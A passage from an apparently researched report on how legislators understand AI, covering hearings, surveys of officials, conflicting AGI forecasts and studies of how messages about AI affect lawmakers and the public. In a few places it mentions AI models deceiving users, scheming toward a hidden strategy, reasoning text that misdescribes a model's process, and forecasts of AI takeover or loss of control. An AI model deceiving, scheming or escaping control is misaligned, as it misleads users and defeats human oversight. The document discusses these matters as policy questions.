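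Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among 16. The paper's appendix lists a more mixed group of 21 witnesses. Eight are labelled "tech industry", three combined industry with academia or research, and two had formerly worked in industry. The other eight were four academics, three representatives of media organisations and New Hampshire's secretary of state. None of the 21 represented a trade union. Thirteen therefore had some industry connection, but they did not all want the same thing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three who combined industry with academia or research, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

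Leach found three recurring narratives. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the same hearing that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the US stock market. Leach notes that Russell did not explain the evidence for this figure at the hearing.

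The second narrative is that nobody can stop AI. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." If enough legislators believe this, they can make it true, because a pause would probably need their votes. The third narrative, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building AI that reflects American values, and that heavy regulation would help China.

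These quotations show that both senators and witnesses used the narratives, but not how common each one was, because Leach gives representative examples rather than counts. They are also weak evidence for Leach's claim that senators took these ideas from industry witnesses. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, while the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same metaphor appeared at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, four hearings before a company founder warned against copying China's approach. The senators may have picked up these ideas from lobbyists or the press, or had them already. Leach was also looking specifically for narratives that drew on industry's framing of the public interest or on familiar ideas of technological progress. Someone looking for unwarranted fear of AI might have found different themes in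 the same 15 hours.

The paper itself makes a contested claim about AI, that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy". In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before, so they had no finished proof to copy. If "copy" includes any new combination of familiar patterns, then much of what human mathematicians do is copying too. A senator who adopted Leach's description would probably underrate current models. The lost qualification about cancer does not depend on this claim, and is still a clear example of how a statement can change from one hearing to the next.

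### Chatbots as advisers

Legislators and their staff increasingly ask AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. In the survey, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%).

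The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes how lawmakers and their staff use AI, based on interviews with more than two dozen of them. One aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. In such cases, a chatbot influences which experts legislators hear from. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation.

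The companies that make these chatbots are among those Congress is deciding how to regulate. That is a reason to check whether the chatbots' answers favour their makers, which neither report tests. The answers may also be out of date, because a model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Unless it searches the web, it may describe a much weaker model as the latest one. A legislator who asks how close AI is to AGI could get a fluent answer that is a year out of date.

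### Surveys of officials

Surveys give a better idea of how common an attitude is, but few include national legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
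| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the change, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences during the year. Across both surveys, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Forty-eight percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community, while 17% expected it to create more. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about international conflict. These results are now dated because the officials were judging AI on the systems of 2022 and 2023.

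British MPs were about as unsure of themselves. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of a representative sample of just over 100 MPs, found that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI.

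Among more recent surveys, HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of responding congressional aides wanted both federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. This result concerns who should regulate AI and is little evidence of what aides think AI can do.

The Institute for Security and Technology asked more directly about AGI in a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, conducted between April and July 2026. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the legislative branch. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most of them expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. More than half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control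 at or above the level they considered acceptable. The respondents are not typical officials, because 93% had already worked on AI policy. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* also says that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the survey's main findings was that the government cannot verify what frontier companies say about their models, which would mean that even experienced officials have to take much of it on trust.

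Surveys of this kind record officials' opinions and confidence, but officials may overestimate or underestimate how much they know. Evidence of specific mistakes has to come from legislators' public statements and the recollections of people who met them.

### Errors on record

The table lists beliefs that legislators or their staff appear to hold. Evidence is "strong" if a public record shows the words or the event, "moderate" if someone who attended the meetings reports that the belief recurs, and "weak" if it is a single case, a vague report or an inference.

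| Belief | Likely effect | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers program each behaviour | Overrates developers' control | UK parliamentarians' surprise on hearing otherwise, reported by García Martínez | Moderate |
| Developers can read a model's reasoning from its internals | Overrates developers' control | One member of the US House, in February 2025 | Weak |
| Existing law already protects AI whistleblowers | Overrates current law | At least five congressional offices, in December 2024 | Moderate |
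| AGI is a single finishing line | Can overrate or underrate AI | Press coverage that legislators may read | Weak |
| AI must be conscious or evil to scheme | Underrates a possible risk | "Some people", according to García Martínez | Weak |
| Chatbots are good only for trivial tasks | Underrates AI | A staffer's remark about "chicken recipes", which García Martínez calls a fairly common view | Moderate |
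| AI can already do what its makers hope it will do | Overrates AI | Blumenthal's remarks about cancer, quoted by Leach | Strong for the words, weak for the belief |
| A chatbot's answer needs no checking | Overrates AI | A pasted answer in a congressional record, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer | Strong for one case, weak for how common it is |

Most of these rows depend on advocates' own reports. The second and third come from an American advocate quoted by García Martínez. That advocate was arguing that AI safety organisations should spend more on advocacy, and stories about ignorant legislators support that argument. García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are polite and rarely say that a meeting wasted their time, so some of their surprise may have been courtesy. The reports could still be true, but a lobbyist for an AI company would probably have told different stories,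 perhaps about exaggerated fears.

The belief that engineers program each behaviour is natural because it is roughly true of ordinary software. Developers of a modern AI model write a program that trains it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model's output improves. When a model deceives a user, there is usually no line of code instructing it to. García Martínez explains this with the slogan that AI is "grown, not built". The slogan could create a new misunderstanding, since developers do choose the training material and which behaviour to reward. These choices give them a great deal of influence over the result, though they can't guarantee it.

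Because of these same numbers, developers cannot simply look inside a model to see why it did something. García Martínez quotes a podcast in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that people understood perhaps 3% of how these systems work. Chatbots that display their reasoning in words may add to the confusion, because that text is also model output and may not accurately describe the process that led to the answer.

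The legal error is easier to identify. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock explains that a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill a gap by protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if they can't point to a law the company has broken. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* still treats the bill as not yet passed. State law can differ, so whether a particular employee is protected can depend on where that person works as well as on federal law.

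García Martínez argues that a system can scheme, or pursue a hidden strategy, because doing so serves its goal, whether or not it feels anything. One parliamentarian expressed a related belief about companies, telling García Martínez that if a system posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". This is partly a prediction about how directors behave, so more information about AI would do little to test it.

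Legislators can also overestimate AI. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's answer, time stamp included, into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill. The mistake came from carelessness rather than a belief about AI, but it shows how an office can rely on a chatbot without checking its work. Senator Tommy Tuberville was more cautious, comparing using ChatGPT to talking to an expert but adding that one doesn't know whether it is completely correct. People can also overestimate how fast AI will become dangerous. At the hearing in 2023, Blumenthal suggested that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". More than three years later, even the best models fall short of that. Blumenthal was describing a possibility, so this is not a clear error, but anyone who had planned around that date would have been too early.

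Thinking of AGI as a single threshold can make people expect too much or too little. Fortune (2026) reported that AGI could be as little as three years away, then called it "superintelligence" in the next sentence, which turned a forecast about AGI into one about something far more capable. Others might make the opposite mistake and assume that nothing important can happen until a company announces AGI. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, avoided both mistakes when a parliamentarian asked him about AGI safety in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he gave no date and replied that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, but that the government had to take the possibility seriously.

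## Conflicting expert forecasts and how non-specialists weigh them

A minister who repeats Narayan's answer about "considerable debate and uncertainty" would still be right at the end of 2026, but several prominent forecasters now expect AGI, or something well beyond it, before 2030. Even a relative sceptic gives a dramatic version of this outcome a one-in-five chance.

### What decision-makers hear in late 2026

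Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October that AGI was two to three years away. In the summer he had said three to five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also reports the new estimate. In November Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg. The same month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

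Christiano has also given a more precise forecast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. They gave odds on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses every human expert.

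| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 |
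| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

Averaging these forecasts would be a mistake because they are about different events. Legg's date is early partly because Minimal AGI requires less than Hassabis's version of AGI. Christiano's forecast also depends on what governments and companies do, so if they slowed development, the absence of superintelligence wouldn't show that he had been wrong.

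Erdil is a sceptic only by comparison, since he sees a 50% chance of full automation by 2040, which would have sounded bold a few years ago. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's test for AGI is easier to meet than many others.

Other sceptics have given later dates, or none. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, suggested in December 2024 that AGI was perhaps 10 or 20 years away. In October 2024, Yann LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and might take much longer. Both forecasts predate AI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

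The sceptics with the strongest case at present accept that AI is improving quickly but expect the economy to change slowly because of regulation, legal liability and the time organisations need to change how they work. Even people who expect superintelligence soon concede part of this. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) explains how he came to expect superintelligence by 2030, after thinking earlier in the year that it was probably most of a decade away. Yet his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

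### Surveys and track records

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates than the table, but they are older. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When asked about the full automation of labour, researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2116. Some of the 69-year gap allows for the time businesses would take to adopt AI, but machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the gap is probably a framing effect.

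A newer survey, from December 2024, asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement among a panel of experts surveyed in 2025. A quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

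Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. "Superforecasters", who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd found that someone who expected events in six to 18 months when the companies promised them in six would have done pretty well. Todd himself often underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

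AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. The website tracks prominent predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the claims that attract the most attention. All four failed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, and three came from heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders' forecasts tend to be too early.

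These records are better evidence about benchmarks and revenue than about AGI. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may still be bad at predicting when AI will match people generally. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts' dates. Readers can reasonably conclude that experts have recently underestimated technical progress, but not that every early date for AGI is right.

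### The majority view of 2025

In early 2025 a legislator could easily have heard that most researchers thought AGI was far away. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) asked why policymakers were acting as if the opposite were true.

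Salvaggio answered that companies need the promise of AGI to attract investment, and that politicians with no immediate solutions to their problems find the promise appealing. Salvaggio also worried that people would use AGI as an excuse for delay, for instance by increasing energy use now in the hope that AGI would solve the climate crisis later.

The survey was weak support for the essay's title even at the time, because its question was about a method rather than a date. A researcher could doubt that scaling alone would lead to AGI and still expect someone to find what was missing within five years. The survey also came before the progress of the following 18 months, so it shouldn't be used as a guide to what researchers think now. Salvaggio's advice to be suspicious of industry proposals that assume AGI is in the public interest is still sensible, since it doesn't depend on when AGI might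 arrive.

### Sharing a date and little else

Experts may disagree about what AGI is, when it will arrive, whether it will cause harm or what governments should do. A legislator who asks only when it will arrive learns very little about the other three questions.

Hassabis and Christiano both expect enormous changes within about three years. Hassabis has said that AGI will have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, ten times as fast. He thinks the problems ahead are difficult but surmountable. Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

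Their advice differs too. 澎湃新闻 reports Hassabis's view that laws made before people understand a technology will almost inevitably be wrong, and that the wrong regulation is worse than none. Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Hassabis was discussing legislation and Christiano was discussing what companies should do, so they may disagree less about policy than they seem to. A committee that heard only "about three years" from each of them would miss these differences in their advice.

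Kokotajlo's and Erdil's odds on an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ by at least 30 percentage points, but Patel, who had expected a debate, found that they agreed on a lot. Both think that even the lower figure is high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. One of their main disagreements was about how well future AI systems would treat people, and whether the fairly good behaviour of current systems is evidence about this.

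Forecast dates depend on questions that a legislator can ask about directly. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether scaling up current methods is enough to reach AGI, how quickly AI will improve once it does much of the work of AI research, and how quickly the economy will absorb it. Two witnesses may both say "2040", one because they doubt current methods and the other because they doubt that businesses will adopt AI quickly. A laboratory breakthrough should change the first witness's forecast but not necessarily the second's.

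### How people choose between experts

A decision-maker usually can't check an expert's technical argument and has to judge the expert instead. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested several ways for a novice to do this, including looking at experts' credentials, interests and biases, track records, and how many other experts agree with them. People also use cues that Goldman would not have recommended, such as whether the expert seems to be on their side.

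Credentials help exclude people who know nothing about AI, but they do little to help choose between Hassabis and Christiano. Hassabis runs one of the world's leading AI companies, and Christiano has led alignment research at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. It is also unclear which credentials are relevant. AI researchers understand the technology but most have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters know how to forecast but most have no technical training in AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

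Apparent self-interest is a useful cue but easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most on AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. A company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, which could make a listener trust him less. But he was speaking as a private citizen and asking companies like OpenAI to slow down, which doesn't obviously serve OpenAI's interests.

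Party can affect whom people regard as an expert. In Druckman's experiment, party labels greatly weakened the effect of wording, which suggests how strong a cue party can be. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with impressive credentials. Participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position on an issue, such as climate change, fitted their own cultural values. If AI safety becomes a partisan issue, legislators may disagree about whether the same witness is an expert.

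Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when their views aren't independent, as with legislators who heard the same briefing. Forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues note, so they can easily make the same mistakes. The more than 1,000 researchers in the December 2024 survey could also share mistakes.

Legislators also notice how extreme a claim is. In September 2026, a researcher who had quit Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) anonymously quotes the top Democrat on a congressional committee, who thought the researcher was wrong. The lawmaker said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

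It is reasonable to discount extreme forecasts, since most predictions of catastrophe have been false and an unusual claim needs more evidence than an ordinary one. But extremeness alone is a poor test of a forecast. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and that Marcus dismissed this forecast as "pure fantasy". A legislator who discounts every extreme forecast will also tend to hear a distorted range of views, because the remaining witnesses will either think the risk is low or have learned to sound as if they do.

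One anonymous remark can't show how common this reaction is, and Salvaggio has described almost the opposite. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that warnings of existential risk have persuaded lawmakers and journalists more than scepticism has, because such warnings fit beliefs formed by decades of science fiction. In the policy meetings Salvaggio attended, people who raised doubts about AGI apologised for sounding like sceptics. This is also personal testimony, from someone on one side of the argument. Both accounts could be accurate, since an alarming claim can attract attention in one office and damage the speaker's credibility in another.

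Another shortcut is to let someone else do the judging. The same anonymous Democrat supported a special committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when the committee could do that work. This is efficient if the committee hears a fair range of experts, but otherwise its mistakes will spread to every office that relies on it.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

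A legislator doesn't always need to know which expert is right. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a safety measure costing $2 billion a year would reduce that loss by 10%, or $100 billion. The measure's expected benefit each year is $100 billion multiplied by the probability of a disaster that year, so the measure is worth paying for if that probability is above 2%.

An expert who puts the probability at 1% expects a benefit of $1 billion and should oppose the measure. An expert who puts it at 10% expects a benefit of $10 billion and should support it. If an equally effective measure cost $0.5 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and both experts should support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

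| Measure | Worth it if yearly probability exceeds | Net yearly benefit at 1% | Net yearly benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $2 billion, removes 10% of the loss | 2% | −$1 billion | +$8 billion |
| Costs $0.5 billion, removes 10% of the loss | 0.5% | +$0.5 billion | +$9.5 billion |
| Costs $20 billion, removes 60% of the loss | 3.3% | −$14 billion | +$40 billion |

The calculation also helps with the $2 billion measure, on which the experts disagree. A legislator who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average of their estimates, 5.5%, and support the measure. The weighted average exceeds 2% as long as the legislator gives the more worried expert more than a one-in-nine chance of being right. Rejecting the measure because the 10% estimate seems extreme therefore requires about 89% confidence that the estimate is wrong.

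These numbers are invented, and real ones would be much harder to obtain. Forecasts often cover several years, so a legislator shouldn't compare them directly with a yearly threshold. A 10% risk each year, for example, amounts to about 27% over three years. The probability of AGI also differs from the probability of disaster. Finally, the calculation requires putting a price on the loss, which people who worry about human extinction may reject.

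The cost of a measure can be as uncertain as the risk. Sarma and colleagues list several costs of regulating too early, such as compliance work that burdens start-ups more than large companies, and research that nobody pursues. These costs are hard to count, while a disaster that followed from a lack of preparation would be obvious. They also note that an appeal to a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending if nobody sets a limit. If the $2 billion measure had another $10 billion in hidden costs, its threshold would rise from 2% to 12%, and even the more worried expert should oppose it.

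### "No-regrets" policies and their limits

The $0.5 billion measure is an example of what people in Washington call a "no-regrets" policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes no-regrets actions as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and the government's capacity to act without requiring confident predictions about AI. On 18 September 2025, the Federation and the Future of Life Institute had brought around 80 people to the US Capitol to discuss AGI, including two Democratic members of the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND and other institutions.

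The participants' views on timing varied widely, and some doubted that any single date was a firm basis for policy. They nevertheless broadly agreed that uncertainty was a reason to plan early. After the forum the Federation proposed that the government should:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and identify warning signs that it is getting close
- build its own capacity to test AI systems
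- run exercises on misuse of AI and loss of control over it
- set up trusted ways for AI companies to report incidents and emerging risks
- create an office to coordinate agencies' work, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

Several of these measures would be useful even if AGI never arrived. A government that can test AI systems can check the ones it already buys, and a good channel for reporting incidents would help with ordinary cyberattacks. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar investments in expertise, testing and international forums, arguing that they would be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

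"Low-regrets" would be a more accurate name than "no-regrets". Someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% should reject even the $0.5 billion measure, unless it has other benefits, and a new coordinating office could waste money. The list came from an event organised with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the Federation says that individual participants did not necessarily endorse it.

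A more serious objection is that measures everyone can accept may be too weak. In the example, the expert who puts the risk at 10% expects to lose $100 billion a year on average, and the $0.5 billion measure removes only $10 billion of that. This expert would much prefer the $20 billion measure in the last row of the table, because its net benefit is $40 billion rather than $9.5 billion. The other expert would consider it a large waste of money. A government that adopts only what both experts support has in effect sided with the less worried one on every expensive measure.

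The objection is stronger if the shortest forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may then not be ready in time. For example, a new testing agency that needs three years to hire its staff would be little help if Christiano is right about the next 12 months. Sarma and colleagues suggest starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly.

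Governments could also agree in advance on what would justify stronger action. Sarma and colleagues say that planners who assume AGI is distant should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because it is hard to judge beforehand how significant each one will be. They also note that AI has already passed milestones, such as professional examinations, that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, without any dramatic change in policy.

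The low-cost measures are worth taking anyway, since they leave a government free to do more later and would give it better evidence for deciding whether to. But governments still have to decide about the expensive ones. Christiano's proposed pause would be very costly if he is wrong about the danger, so a government could regret adopting it.

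## Studies of how vivid messages affect legislators and the public

A government considering something as expensive as Christiano's pause will hear many vivid statements about it from campaigners and companies, who expect them to work. Vivid statements are short, concrete and emotionally striking claims, such as a warning of extinction or a number of jobs lost. Researchers have tested such messages mainly on the public, and very few studies have tested messages about AI on decision-makers. The largest experiment on legislators measured whether their offices clicked on links.

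### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Each office received one of six emails at random. The email contained a story about AI, factual information about AI, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each of the three types came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about social and ethical effects. One of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

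Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more resources and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

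The percentages are relative, and the study's abstract doesn't give the click rates behind them, so campaign planners can't tell from it how many more offices engaged. If the researchers divided the offices equally, about 2,400 received each kind of email. If 3% of the control group engaged, or about 73 offices, a 34% increase would add 25 offices, and stories would have engaged only four or five more offices than expert information. If 30% of the control group engaged, the same increase would add about 250 offices. The control email also linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase may be because a story or fact sheet about AI is more interesting than an organisation's home page.

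A click also doesn't show that a legislator's view changed. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and people open links about things they disagree with. Both parties engaged equally with the two versions, but Hatz and colleagues found that Republican local officials were less supportive than Democrats of AI regulation in general, and of specific measures such as bias audits for hiring software. A Republican and a Democrat could both click on the story about Robert Williams and then vote differently on a facial recognition bill. The experiment does show that a short email can win some attention for AI, which is the first step in agenda-setting.

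Stories may do better on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. However, the legislators who received them had already championed the issue, and most state legislators in 2021 had shown no such interest in AI.

### Whether Congress follows the public

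In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied where legislators' interest in AI normally comes from, which an experiment with emails can't show. The data, from 2017 to 2019, consist of 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

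Schiff then compared the weekly counts using a time-series method that accounts for each group's own trends. Otherwise, any two groups that were both tweeting more about AI each year would seem to influence each other. The table shows how much the second group's weekly output rose above its average when the first group's rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual increase.

| Who may influence whom | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
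|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | 22% | 20% | 13% | 4% |
| *New York Times* on Congress | 13% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Congress on public | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Congress on *New York Times* | 9% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The figures for all messages and for innovation are statistically significant, but those for ethics and competition are not. In a second analysis, Schiff tested all three groups together to see whether one group's attention predicted another's in later weeks. The public again seemed to lead Congress, and its attention explained about 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. The newspaper's influence was borderline.

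Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it talks about AI's economic side, but has no special influence on ethics. The second conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the estimate for ethics is 13%, which is uncertain but not close to zero, and a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be chance. The trends support that conclusion better. Over three years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's, so something other than these members of the public must have drawn legislators' attention to ethics.

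The results are also small in absolute terms, since a 22% rise amounts to one and a half extra congressional tweets a week. Schiff acknowledges that a news event could have prompted the public and Congress to tweet in the same week without either influencing the other. People who use the hashtag #AI aren't a cross-section of voters. Finally, the three frames did not include AI safety, which became prominent later, so the study provides little evidence on warnings about AGI.

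*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a later study of state legislators. The study found that legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If AI follows this pattern, a few committed activists in a district may influence legislators more than a large but mild shift in public opinion.

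### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics believe that warnings of extinction do harm by distracting people from problems such as biased software. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Hanna and Bender made a case similar to the editorial's that year in *Scientific American*, and also complained that companies produce or fund too much of the research that AI policy relies on.

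Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

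The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. Their readers also rated AI as more capable of causing those, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

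The only sign of distraction came in May, when the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger June experiment, the ratings rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance, so the May result was probably a fluke.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence against the version in which hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But respondents could rate every harm as serious without having to divide time or money between them, while a parliamentary committee that discusses superintelligence for a day can't use the same day to discuss biased hiring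 software. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments are also discouraging for people who want voters to worry about extinction. Even participants who had just read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. These results are from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

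### Human-like wording and a text about catastrophe

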